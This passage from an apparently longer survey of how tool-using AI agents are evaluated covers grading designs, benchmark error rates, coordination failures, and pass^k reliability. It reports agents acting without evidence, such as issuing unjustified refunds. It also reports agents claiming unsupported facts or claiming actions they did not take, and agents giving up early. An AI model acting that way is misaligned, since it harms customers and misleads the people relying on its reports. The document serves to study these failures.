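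All three runs of the trip would probably lose marks. The claim of free cancellation in the lucky run has no support in its record. The run with the wrong total contradicts the calculator's result, though the grader can notice this only if the summary includes that result. The detour run has a redundant call, and the grading instructions count a correctly completed portion of a task with one redundant call as "0% perfect". It isn't clear how much of a run a "portion" covers, so the deduction could be small or large.

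Wang and colleagues asked three people to rate their agreement with the model's marks, from 0 (disagreement) to 2 (full agreement). The average rating was 1.43. It was 1.09 without the detailed rubric and 0.95 when a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, did the grading. The raters could see the model's marks, which probably made them more likely to agree than if they had graded the runs themselves.

### The three runs side by side

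| Design | Lucky run | Detour run | Wrong-total run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact sequence of calls | fails | fails | passes |
| Set of tools (F1) | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Milestones | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Final database only | passes | passes | passes |
| Final database and required total | passes | passes | fails |
| Code checks on the plan | passes | passes | fails |
| Rubric graded by a model | loses marks for unsupported claims | may lose marks for the extra call | loses marks if the grader notices |

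The milestones can detect the skipped lookups and the wrong total without penalising the detour, but only if the list includes the lookup and the total. The rubric can also detect both errors, but it may penalise the detour. The final-database check with a required total and the code checks on the plan probably match a traveller's judgement, and both accept the lucky run.

### How often verdicts are wrong

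*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared 496 official verdicts with those of three experts, who read the full record of each run. The experts disagreed with 92 of the official verdicts (18.5%).

| Benchmark | Who or what decides | Runs | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench, retail | code: final database and required facts | 112 | 9.8% |
| MCP-Atlas | language model | 89 | 13.5% |
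| BFCL v4 | code: calls and simulated state | 200 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | language model | 95 | 30.5% |

Code was not consistently more accurate than a language model at judging runs. BFCL sometimes failed a run over punctuation or an irrelevant field. The comparison is rough because each benchmark used different tasks and only one agent. Vaghasiya and colleagues are also promoting their own benchmark, which checks facts with code first and uses a model only for qualities such as the clarity of a message. It agreed with the experts in 95.5% of 420 cases and was too strict in the other 19.

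Model graders can also give different verdicts on the same input. One agent's score on LiveMCPBench ranged from 57.9% to 76.8% over 23 complete runs, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points, so two runs would typically differ by about six points. Some of that variation comes from the agent and some from the grader, which writes new criteria each time it grades a task. Zhang and colleagues tested the MCP-Atlas grader alone by giving it identical input more than once, and its verdict changed on 72 of 500 tasks.

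Reference answers can be wrong too. In one τ²-bench task, a customer cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. Those cost \$402 and \$306, so the agent answered \$708. The scoring program failed the run because it required the string "1628", a total that included the reservations the customer was cancelling. If a typo had made 2,190 the required total in the trip task, the wrong-total run would pass and the careful run would fail.

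Replaying the reference solution doesn't show whether it follows the policy. Suppose an author misreads a refund policy and writes a forbidden refund into the reference. The replay produces a database that contains the refund, so the reference passes its own test. To find the error, an audit has to compare the reference with the policy. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors of this kind.

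Defects vary widely between benchmarks and even within one. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) found no major problems and only five minor ones in the 114 telecom tasks of τ²-bench, but found major problems in 77 of the 225 tasks in the coding benchmark Aider Polyglot. The audit involved reading the tasks without running them, so it could have missed problems that appear only when an agent does something unexpected.

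### Outcome or process

Supporters of outcome checks argue that users care about the result and that agents can reach it in many ways. Supporters of process checks reply that a good result can come from luck or from breaking a rule. Yao and colleagues accept part of this objection, calling their reward "necessary but not sufficient" because an agent might return an item without asking the customer to confirm and still leave the database in the correct state.

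How often a run reaches a correct result through a bad process depends heavily on how a bad process is defined. In *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026), 151 of the 164 runs (92%) that passed every check on the final state broke at least one rule about the process. In *AgentLens* (2026), a study of coding agents, only 10.7% of 1,136 passing runs were "Lucky Passes", meaning that a weak process had produced a correct result. The first study counted any deviation that its rules could detect, and the paper acknowledges that the seriousness of each one depends on the field, so its figure is not evidence that 92% of the successes were undeserved.

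Luck matters less when a benchmark has many tasks and guessing rarely works. Suppose an agent properly solves a share $s$ of the tasks and guesses on the rest, with probability $g$ of guessing correctly. Its expected score on an outcome check is

$$s + (1 - s)g.$$

With $s = 0.6$, the score is 73% when the agent chooses among three hotels ($g = 1/3$) and almost exactly 60% when it chooses among a thousand plans. If two agents guess equally well, guessing shrinks the gap between their scores by a factor of $1 - g$ but doesn't reverse their order. An outcome check is therefore weakest when there are few options, as when the agent must either grant or refuse a refund.

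Process checks, by contrast, can reject valid alternatives like the detour. Outcome checks can also reject correct runs when they allow for too few correct results. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. In WebArena, 21.7% of these runs gave acceptable answers that the answer matching had rejected. In OSWorld, 14.0% reached valid solutions that the final-state checks had missed.

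A compromise is to require evidence without prescribing the steps an agent must take. *READY or Not* (2026) allows requirements on the process only if observable evidence can support them, such as retrieved sources, tool calls or changes to the data. *GroundEval* (2026) also scores what the agent visibly did, since a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. When the agent's messages and the database conflict, Zhang and colleagues judge the run by the database, because an agent can write that it has cancelled a booking without doing so.

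VAKRA's scoring comes close to this compromise because it requires certain information but no particular route. It would fail the lucky run and pass the detour run, and it would fail the wrong-total run because it also judges the final answer. But the result depends on which information the reference contains. If the reference looked up all three hotels, an agent that checked only hotel A, found that it met every requirement and booked it would fail for lacking the details of B and C. That agent had all the evidence it needed, because the travellers asked for a suitable hotel within their budget. A reference for this task should require only the details of the hotel that the agent books.

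## Coordination failures and where they begin

The lucky run booked the right trip without the evidence to support it. Many failed runs look similar in the record, because every call has the right format and the APIs accept all of them. A coordination failure is a run that fails because of how the agent ordered its calls, connected them or left some out, even if each call is valid by itself. One example is the agent that picked hotel C without looking it up.

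### Malformed calls and teams of agents

Malformed calls are a different problem, and they have become rare. Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, examined 19,574 steps that the model MiroThinker-30B took on four sets of web-search tasks and found something wrong with 7,242 of them. Only 120 of these, or 0.6% of all steps, had a call that couldn't be parsed or had missing or invalid arguments. Another 647 named a tool that didn't exist. The largest group, 4,627 steps, used a real tool for a job it didn't suit, such as typing a web address into a text search instead of opening the page.

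Research on teams of agents also uses the word "coordination", usually to mean communication. In *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), one agent reads the requirements, a second does the work and a third approves it, and the operating system stops each from doing the others' jobs. On average, only 21% of the key details that the planning agent passed on showed up in the working agent's calls and their results. The approving agents accepted 49% of the submissions that the grading program rejected. Information gets lost in *TeamBench* because no agent has all of it, whereas in the trip for three a single agent has the whole record and still fails to connect the parts. *Beyond the Leaderboard* also separates tool-call errors, planning failures and failures between agents.

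### Six forms

Suppose again that the agent planning the trip has a booking tool.

| Form | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | never makes a call that a later one depends on | books hotel C without looking up any hotel |
| Acting too early | makes the necessary call, but after the action | books hotel B, then opens its details and finds that it had only one room |
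| Value bound to the wrong entity | uses the right kind of fact from the wrong record | reads "free cancellation" in A's details and books C because of it |
| Stale value | uses a fact that has since changed | sees two free rooms at A, spends twenty calls on trains, and books after another guest has taken one |
| Unfinished workflow | stops after some of the necessary actions | books the hotel and the outbound train but not the return |
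| Fruitless repetition | repeats a failing call without changing what made it fail | keeps searching for a departure date in the past |

A run can have several of these faults, and one can lead to another. A program can easily find some of them. *Prefix Executability* (2026) replays an agent's calls in order and stops at the first one that can't run because its arguments don't fit the tool, a value from an earlier call is missing, or a stated precondition doesn't hold. This finds the search for a past date but would miss the booking of hotel C, which the booking service accepts.

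*Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a tool runs only after the software has tied each required target to a specific identifier. A tool that cancels meetings, for example, needs a specific calendar event, not just "the meeting with Anna". This would prevent guesses, but it would not help an agent that swaps two digits and looks up the wrong hotel, since the wrong identifier is just as specific as the right one.

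### SafeActBench

Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built the benchmark SafeActBench to find the point at which a run goes wrong. They study consequential actions, meaning calls that change something outside the agent, such as a refund or an email. In their main example, a customer wants a refund for charge C2, a duplicate. Before issuing it, the agent has to establish that C2 is a duplicate, that the shop can still refund it, and what the amount was. If $\mathcal{R}(a)$ is the set of facts that an action $a$ requires, then

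$$\text{Supported}(a) \iff \text{every } r \in \mathcal{R}(a) \text{ is established before } a.$$

An agent that issues the right refund without collecting these facts fails the case, as the lucky run would. The agent can collect them in any order and needs only those relevant to the action it takes.

The scoring program keeps an evidence ledger, which lists each fact with the call that returned it and the record it describes. If the agent looked up charge C1 and saw $49.99, that is no evidence about the amount of C2, even if both charges were $49.99. The same applies to results of the agent's own actions, so if a refund returns the reference R42, a later notice to the customer has to contain R42 and not another refund's reference. A program with fixed rules then replays the run and checks it against the ledger, and no language model takes part in the scoring.

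The 656 cases fall into five protocols.

| Protocol | What the agent has to do | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Static judgment | say whether to allow, block or defer a ready-made action | 86 |
| No action | complete the necessary investigation and correctly change nothing | 175 |
| One action | collect the evidence, then take exactly one correct action | 131 |
| Chain | take two or more actions in sequence, passing results along | 132 |
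| Graph | take two or more actions with dependencies that can branch and join | 132 |

The cases cover six fields, including customer service, healthcare and smart homes. In the interactive protocols, a correct run needs 5.6 to 7.1 specific lookups on average, and as many as 17. The graph cases average 3.8 actions each.

Lin and colleagues checked their scoring more carefully than most benchmark makers do. Reviewers judged 300 decisions by the tested agents and compared their judgments with the scoring program's results. The program had wrongly accepted three of the 150 actions it counted as supported and wrongly rejected two of the other 150. An earlier audit had found four valid runs that the program failed because of a date-handling error, which the researchers fixed before the main evaluation. These checks cover whether a single action was supported, not the verdict on a whole case. A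 case can also fail on a technicality, as when Claude correctly found that proof of a cancellation was unavailable and took no action, but reported "block" where the answer key had "defer".

### Good judges, weaker agents

The researchers tested five models, each in its maker's own harness and in a shared one called Inspect, which makes ten combinations. Each combination ran every case three times.

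| Model | Harness | Static judgment | No action | One action | Chain | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Code | 97.7% | 63.4% | 60.3% | 60.6% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Inspect | 96.5% | 58.9% | 54.2% | 59.1% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 96.5% | 65.7% | 52.7% | 58.3% | 64.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Inspect | 94.2% | 59.4% | 47.3% | 55.3% | 60.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek Harness | 96.5% | 49.1% | 61.1% | 65.2% | 59.1% |
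| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Inspect | 83.7% | 56.0% | 49.6% | 56.8% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Qwen Code | 91.9% | 72.6% | 58.8% | 59.8% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | Inspect | 94.2% | 67.4% | 60.3% | 54.5% | 52.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | ZCode | 97.7% | 34.3% | 32.1% | 12.1% | 34.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Inspect | 77.9% | 44.0% | 31.3% | 22.0% | 41.7% |

Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code judged 97.7% of the static cases correctly but completed only 60% to 66% of the interactive ones. It did about as well on chains and graphs of actions as on single actions, which suggests that dependencies between actions were not the main difficulty, although the three categories use different cases.

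The static and interactive cases also differ from one another, so Lin and colleagues gave three combinations of model and harness the same 100 one-action cases in both forms. In the static version, the agent received all the evidence and a proposed action. In the interactive version, it had to find the evidence and work out the action itself. DeepSeek in Inspect scored 95% on the static version and 52% on the interactive version, GLM in Inspect scored 97% and 28%, and GLM in ZCode scored 99% and 33%.

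The gaps were much smaller in a second comparison, where the interactive agent also received a proposed action and only had to gather the evidence and then allow, block or defer the action. Claude in Claude Code scored 100.0% on the static version and 94.9% on the interactive one, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex scored 99.0% and 93.9%. Unlike in the main test, the agent did not have to construct the action, and the score counted only its decision, not whether it had collected every required fact first. These agents could therefore usually find enough evidence to decide correctly. The much lower scores in the main test probably come from having to construct the action and collect every required fact, especially the latter.

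### Most single-action failures begin before the action

The researchers then located the failures. The table gives the results for each model in its maker's harness.

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action: stopped before finishing the investigation | 34.9% | 29.7% | 35.4% | 21.7% | 62.9% |
| One action: acted before the evidence was complete, among runs that acted | 38.8% | 45.8% | 38.9% | 37.3% | 66.9% |
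| One action: succeeded, among runs that acted on complete evidence | 100.0% | 97.2% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| Chain: lacked a required fact at some action | 36.4% | 29.5% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 80.3% |
| Graph: lacked a required fact at some action | 24.2% | 27.3% | 24.2% | 31.1% | 61.4% |
| Chain: left the workflow incomplete after acting | 27.3% | 20.5% | 21.2% | 26.5% | 33.3% |
| Graph: left the workflow incomplete after acting | 16.7% | 21.2% | 24.2% | 28.8% | 14.4% |

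In nine of the ten combinations, at most about two in every 100 one-action runs failed after the agent had all the evidence and acted. The exception was DeepSeek in Inspect, with about ten. Claude in Claude Code had no such failures. Lin and colleagues write that failures "often" begin before execution, which is an understatement for single actions.

The results are less one-sided in the multi-action cases. Claude lacked a required fact in 36.4% of its chain runs and failed 39.4% of them, so missing evidence can account for nearly all of those failures. DeepSeek in Inspect failed 43.2% of its chain runs but lacked a required fact in only 12.1% and left the workflow incomplete in 12.1%. Even if no run had both problems, at least 19 of those 43.2 percentage points must have another explanation.

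The figures depend on what the benchmark counts as complete evidence. An agent that makes five of six required lookups before acting counts the same as one that makes none. Some of the unfinished investigations may also be runs that reached the ten-minute limit or the cap on lookups, which the researchers scored as failures.

In one printed run, Claude had to submit a compliance report, archive the receipt, create a reminder for the deadline and close the filing. It did the first three correctly and passed the right references along, but the simulated service rejected the last step because Claude had never read the rule that governs closing. In another, GPT-5.6 Sol looked up everything it needed to submit a bibliography, including the identifier `cites_filtered_v3`, but submitted `cset_filtered_61` instead. Failures like this, which begin after the agent has all the information it needs,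 are rare.

The harness can change the kind of failure without changing the failure rate. GLM-5.2 failed 68% of the one-action cases in ZCode and 69% in Inspect. In ZCode, it acted too early in 66% of all runs and failed to act in 1%. In Inspect, it acted too early in 29% and failed to act in 37%. Comparing only the failure rates would miss that the agent tends to issue unjustified refunds in ZCode and more often leaves customers waiting in Inspect.

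### Looking without finding

Agents could act too early because they don't look for the evidence, or because they act regardless of what they find. To separate these explanations, Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable in each of 43 one-action cases. They tested DeepSeek, GLM and Qwen, each in its maker's harness. The agents acted 37 to 45 percentage points less often than when the record was available, but they still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs with an action, the agent had looked in the right place, calling the tool that should have supplied the missing record. The data don't show whether the agents had noticed that the record was missing before they acted.

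Explicitly warning agents that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe made little difference. DeepSeek and Qwen each acted in 21 cases instead of 23, and GLM acted in 20 with or without the warning. Surprisingly, agents acted much less often when the requester claimed to have already checked the missing record. DeepSeek and Qwen then acted in only six cases each, and GLM in ten. Agents seem to be more cautious when a claim conflicts with the record than when the record has a gap.

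If missing evidence is the problem, software that collects it should help. The researchers tried this with a program that searches the available information tools before the agent submits its plan, within the same limit on lookups. GLM in ZCode improved from 12.1% to 58.0% on chains and from 34.1% to 68.0% on graphs. Claude in Claude Code hardly changed, going from 60.6% to 60.4% on chains and from 65.9% to 66.3% on graphs.

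The diagnostics support only limited conclusions. Nearly all of Claude's failed chains lacked a required fact, but an automatic search for facts did not fix them. The search may have found the wrong records or used up lookups that Claude needed, or Claude may have had trouble recognising which facts the action required. When the agent had to list its open questions and choose the lookups itself, Qwen gained 11.6 points across the interactive cases and Claude lost 9.1.

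### When the tools themselves fail

In SafeActBench, a record may be missing, but the tools otherwise work as documented. In June 2026, *Beyond Function Calling* introduced ToolBench-X, a benchmark that takes tasks agents could solve with working tools and breaks the tools in five ways, always leaving at least one route to the right answer. The benchmark has 1,106 tasks, which twelve models attempted.

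| Fault | What the agent meets | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Output drift | the right value in an unexpected form, such as with a unit added | 58% |
| Specification drift | a tool that no longer matches its description, such as a renamed field | 42% |
| Execution failure | a timeout or crash after a correct call | 33% |
| Cross-source conflict | two tools whose results disagree or are incomplete | 32% |
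| Invocation error | arguments that get lost or altered on the way to the tool | 26% |

The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 solved 45.3%. Models did best when the value they needed was already visible and only needed cleaning up. They did worst when a call they had written correctly was changed before it reached the tool, which an agent can detect only by comparing the result with its request.

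After the first failed call, every model most often called the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases, and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. Retrying makes sense after a timeout but is useless after a renamed field. A model's retry rate had little to do with its score.

The paper sorts the failed runs by what the agent did next. In 48.6% of them, the agent kept calling tools without recovering, and in 26.7% it gave up early or returned an invalid answer. In the rest, the agent either used too few of the tools or had the results and still produced a wrong answer. The sorting rule uses medians as its cut-offs, which are three calls after the first error and as many calls in total as the task has tools. If the medians come from these same failed runs, the 48.6% is partly a product of the rule, because roughly half of any set of runs lies above its own median.

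The experiment with hints is better evidence. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models got another chance at tasks they had failed, with either ten more rounds of interaction or a short explanation of what was wrong with the tools. The extra rounds raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, and the explanation raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. GPT-5.4 mini, for instance, reached 52.0% with more rounds and 84.0% with the explanation. Most of these agents could therefore work around a fault once they knew what it was. However, an explanation of a fault also suggests the remedy, so the experiment doesn't completely separate recognising a problem from knowing what to do about it.

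### ComplexMCP

*ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines faults with dependencies between tools. The agent has more than 300 tools, about half of which belong to seven simulated applications for purposes such as messaging, shopping, flights and stocks. The tools within an application depend on one another. To send a message, an agent may first have to turn on a network accelerator, find the recipient's user number, unblock the contact and obtain permission. The other half are independent tools such as unit converters, so the total overstates how interconnected the benchmark is.

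A seed number determines each application's starting data and which calls fail. An evaluator can change the seed to get new conditions or reuse it to repeat the same faults. People wrote the 47 tasks and their solutions, and the longest solutions take more than 60 calls.

The scoring program compares the data before and after the run. Let $T$ be the number of items that should change, $M$ the number that the agent changed correctly, and $M_b$ the number it changed but should have left alone. The completion rate is $R_c = M/T$ and the misbehaving rate is $R_b = M_b/T$. A run passes only if $R_c = 1$ and $R_b = 0$. If the trip requires three bookings and the agent makes two of them, plus an unrequested restaurant reservation, then $R_c$ is 2/3 and $R_b$ is 1/3.

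| | Tasks passed | Completion rate | Working calls per task | Calls in the wrong format per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteers | 93.6% | 97.7% | 10.1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.3% | 85.8% | 10.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.7% | 81.2% | 9.4 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 41.8% | 75.5% | 9.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 19.1% | 24.6% | 2.6 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.5% | 25.6% | 18.7 | 6.46 |

Apart from the small Llama model, hardly any model in the table wrote a call in the wrong format. All of the models are from 2025 or earlier. With 47 tasks, a difference of a few points between two models means little, but the gap between the models and the human volunteers, who used the same tools and instructions, is much too large to be chance.

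Gemini 3 Flash made as many working calls as the volunteers and 85.8% of the necessary changes, so most of its failures were near-misses. GPT-5.1 made about a quarter as many calls. When a tool failed, it often apologised and gave up even though the fault was temporary, which Li and colleagues call "strategic defeatism". In the ToolBench-X runs, agents mostly did the reverse and persisted without making progress. The results don't conflict, because the two benchmarks use different models and faults, but always retrying would help in this benchmark and waste calls in ToolBench-X.

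According to Li and colleagues, the most widespread habit is assuming that an application starts out empty. In one example, the agent has to buy some items, and the shopping cart already contains a banana from an earlier session. The agent adds the requested items and checks out without looking in the cart, so the user also pays for the banana. Each call the agent makes is correct, but it never makes the call to check the cart. This missing prerequisite is harder to recognize than the skipped hotel lookup because the request doesn't hint at it, whereas the hotel user explicitly asked for free cancellation.

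Tools that a request doesn't hint at also cause problems when software shortens the tool list. Nothing in "send Anna a message" resembles the description of a network accelerator, so a search by similarity is likely to leave it out. Gemini 3 Flash passed 55.3% of the tasks when it saw all 300 tool descriptions, 13.5% when it saw only the 30 most similar to the request, and 36.9% when it could search for tools as it worked.

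### Planning scored apart from calling

If most failures come from how an agent connects its calls, a benchmark could score the plan and the calls separately. *OrchestrationBench* (Ahn, Lee et al., 2026) does this for consumer services in 17 domains, with nearly 100 simulated tools and parallel versions in English and Korean. A main model divides the user's request into workflows and gives each to another model, which makes the calls. In one example, a user wants a flight to Seoul, a hotel near a conference centre, and the itinerary sent to the team. The plan should have two independent workflows for the bookings and a third that sends the itinerary once both are done.

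The planning score compares the model's plan with a reference plan by graph edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other. Ahn and colleagues divide this distance by the largest possible distance and subtract the result from 1, so an identical plan scores 1. Giving a step to the wrong model counts four times as much as marking its status wrongly, a weighting they admit has no empirical basis. They separately score whether the model was right to make a call at all and whether its calls had the right tools and arguments. Some requests should not lead to a call because they lack information or break a rule, such as a request for a dentist's appointment at 4:10 when the practice books only on the hour and half-hour.

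| Model (English version) | Planning | Decision to call or not | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.850 | 0.724 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.792 | 0.857 | 0.808 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.773 | 0.868 | 0.885 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.744 | 0.860 | 0.861 |
| GPT-5 (low reasoning) | 0.583 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.462 | 0.725 | 0.752 |

Ahn and colleagues conclude that models call tools about equally well and differ mainly in planning. Fifteen of the 16 models scored between 0.75 and 0.89 on calls but between 0.46 and 0.85 on planning. (The other, EXAONE 4.0, scored 0.534 on calls and 0.057 on planning.) The conclusion holds for the English version, but in Korean the same 15 models varied as much in recognising when not to make a call, from 0.43 to 0.81, as they did in planning.

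A model can get a low planning score even if its plan would succeed. The researchers have rules for when a request should become one workflow or two, and a model that divides the work differently loses points. For example, finding a celebrity's birthday and then their star sign counts as one workflow. GPT-5's low score may partly reflect these rules, and the low reasoning setting probably lowered it too.

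The design also leaves out much of what makes coordination difficult. At each step, the model receives a history in which every earlier step succeeded. A bad plan therefore doesn't affect later calls, and Ahn and colleagues expect that success rates would be lower if it did. The benchmark's scores show which models produce good plans, but not how often a plan fails during execution. SafeActBench tests that, and its strongest agents seem to have had the most trouble deciding when they had enough information to act.

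### One failed run, several causes

To report what share of failures comes from planning or early stopping, researchers have to assign a cause to each failed run. They define that cause in different ways. Many look for the earliest step whose correction would have made the run succeed, while *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) uses the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable.

The earliest step worth correcting can come well before the step that makes failure inevitable. Suppose the agent planning the trip makes its searches, skips the lookups, picks hotel C, adds up the total and calls the validator. The validator reports that C has no free cancellation, and the agent submits the plan anyway. The earliest step worth correcting is the choice of C without a lookup. Only the submission made failure inevitable, because until then the agent could have switched to hotel A. A program that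 looks for the first call that couldn't run would find nothing, because every call ran.

Even with a shared definition, people and models reading the same record often choose different steps. In *ReCast* (2026), three language models looked for the root cause of each of 1,496 failed runs. All three agreed on 766 runs (51%), and two of the three agreed on another 346. The remaining 384 went to human reviewers. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the critical step in each run. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), was 0.91 on runs from τ²-bench but 0.674 on longer runs with more code. The lower figure overstates their agreement because it excludes runs on which no two of them agreed.

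Some projects use a convention to avoid disagreement over where a failure began. *SearchAuditor* (2026) gives every run exactly one root cause and also counts a range of neighbouring steps as correct. A single person labelled each run, so there is no way to tell how often a second person would have chosen differently.

Agreement among readers wouldn't settle the matter either, since they can agree on a step that did no harm. In the search-agent study by Yu and colleagues, a language model judged that GPT-5 mini had stopped searching too early on 75 questions in one set of 100. Yet GPT-5 mini answered 41 of the 100 correctly, so at least 16 of the 75 runs judged to have stopped too early gave the right answer, and stopping early can't have caused a failure in those. Where such a run did fail, its record alone doesn't show whether further searching would have led to the right answer.

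*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) argues more generally that a label based on reading a finished record can't distinguish a cause from something that merely occurred alongside the failure. To find out, an evaluator has to restore the run to the suspected step, change that step and let the agent continue. The paper found few studies that do so. Sandboxes and seeds are useful here too, because an evaluator can't rewind a live booking service.

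*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same model choose again at a given step and measures how much the chance of success changes. The paper tests the method on artificial cases with known causes. These tests show that the calculation works, but not how the method performs on real failures.

The method also handles errors that interact. Suppose the agent picked hotel C in one step and the late train T2 in another, and would never notice either mistake. Correcting only the hotel leaves a late arrival, and correcting only the train leaves a hotel without free cancellation. The run fails after either correction alone, so under the usual definition it has no decisive step. *Causal Agent Replay* assigns blame in such cases with the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each correction adds over every possible order of the corrections. In either order, the second correction turns failure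 into success, so each mistake receives half the blame.

A repair that works in replay need not address the original cause, as *ReplayRCA* (2026) acknowledges. The paper gives credit for a diagnosis if applying the suggested repair and continuing the run from there succeeds. In the run that ended with hotel C, telling the agent to obey the validator would probably rescue the trip, although the trouble began with the skipped lookup. Both repairs are useful to a developer, but restoring the lookup changes how the agent gathers facts, while obeying the validator changes how it responds to warnings.

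The SafeActBench diagnostics and the error annotation in DeepPlanning can count a run under several categories rather than just one. Their percentages therefore don't add up to 100, and readers can't tell from them how many runs would succeed if one kind of error disappeared.

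## Repeated runs, test conditions and what a score means

An agent can fail a task in one run and complete the same task in the next, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. With only one run per task, nobody can tell whether an agent always fails certain tasks or occasionally fails all of them.

### From pass@1 to pass^k

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") with τ-bench to measure how consistently an agent succeeds over repeated runs. It is the chance that k runs of the same task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. pass@1 is the chance that a single run succeeds, averaged the same way. Programming benchmarks often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, which makes sense when unit tests can pick out the program that works. It makes less sense for refunds, because a wrong first attempt has already moved money.

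Let $\theta_x$ be the chance that the agent completes task $x$ in one run. If the runs are independent, all $k$ succeed with probability $\theta_x^k$, and averaging over $M$ tasks gives

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} \theta_x^k, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{x} \left(1 - (1-\theta_x)^k\right).$$

Pass^k raises each task's success rate to the power k before averaging over tasks, so it depends on how success is spread across them. Suppose one agent always completes the same 60% of the tasks and never completes the rest, while another has a 60% chance on every task. Both have a pass@1 of 60%, but the first has a pass^8 of 60% and the second a pass^8 of $0.6^8$, or 1.7%. For a given pass@1, pass^k is lowest when all tasks are equally hard for the agent.

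Since $\theta_x$ is unknown, it must be estimated from $n$ runs with $c$ successes. Yao and colleagues use $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the share of possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes. With three successes in four runs, three of the six possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimate for $k=2$ is 50%. The simpler estimator $(c/n)^k$ gives 56% here and is too high on average.

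### 507 business tasks, 20 runs each

Thinkingbox is a Microsoft sandbox with a benchmark of 507 business workflows covering retail, travel, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consultancy. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times on every task, for a total of 10,140 runs per model. The agent talks to a simulated customer, and a program compares the final database with the one correct result. Only 30 tasks also have a check on what the agent tells the customer.

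Claude Opus 5 scored 66.50% on pass@1 but 47.53% on pass^20, while Kimi-K3 scored 57.37% and 17.60%. If all tasks had been equally hard for Opus, its pass^20 would have been $0.665^{20}$, or about 0.03%. It must therefore complete many tasks almost every time and others rarely or never.

| Model | pass@1 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed all 20 times | Share passed all 20 times | Published pass^20 |
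|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 106 | 241 | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 45 | 128 | 25.2% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 67 | 82 | 16.2% | 22.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 147 | 231 | 45.6% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 31 | 68 | 13.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 54 | 38 | 7.5% | 10.9% |

The last two columns differ because they use different estimates. With 20 runs and $k=20$, Yao and colleagues' formula counts only the tasks that the agent passed every time. Li and colleagues prefer the simpler formula because the strict one gives zero to any task with a single failure and so can't separate weak models. But the simpler formula tends to overestimate reliability. For a task with a true success rate of 95%, the chance of 20 successes in a row is 36%, while the simpler estimate averages 52%. The published figure for Opus 5 equals its strict count, so that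 column uses a stricter formula for Opus than for the other models. The ranking of these six models is the same with either formula.

Opus 5 had mixed results on only 160 tasks, compared with 408 for Kimi-K3. Opus failed 106 tasks in all 20 runs, while Kimi never passed only 31, so Kimi must have passed at least 75 of those 106 at least once. Those tasks are possible, and Opus presumably makes the same mistake on them each time. Kimi would complete more tasks if somebody could recognise a correct result and restore the database after each wrong one, because it succeeded at least once on 93.9% of tasks, against 79.1% for Opus. Without such a check, Opus is much the safer choice.

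Pass^20 measures whether an agent completes the same request 20 times, so a high score doesn't mean that it can handle 20 different customers in a row. Opus has about a 0.03% chance of completing all of 20 requests drawn at random from the benchmark, however its failures are spread across requests.

Some researchers try to separate consistency from ability. *SEATauBench* (2026), which translates τ-bench's tasks into Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1. With the strict counts for $k=20$, the ratio is 0.71 for Opus 5 and 0.23 for Kimi-K3. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* averages $(2\hat p - 1)^2$ over the tasks, where $\hat p$ is the share of successful runs on a task. This equals 1 for a task that the agent always passes or always fails and 0 for a task that it passes half the time. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside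 an accuracy score. The paper applied this and several other measures to 15 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over 24 months of releases.

### The same tasks with a different score

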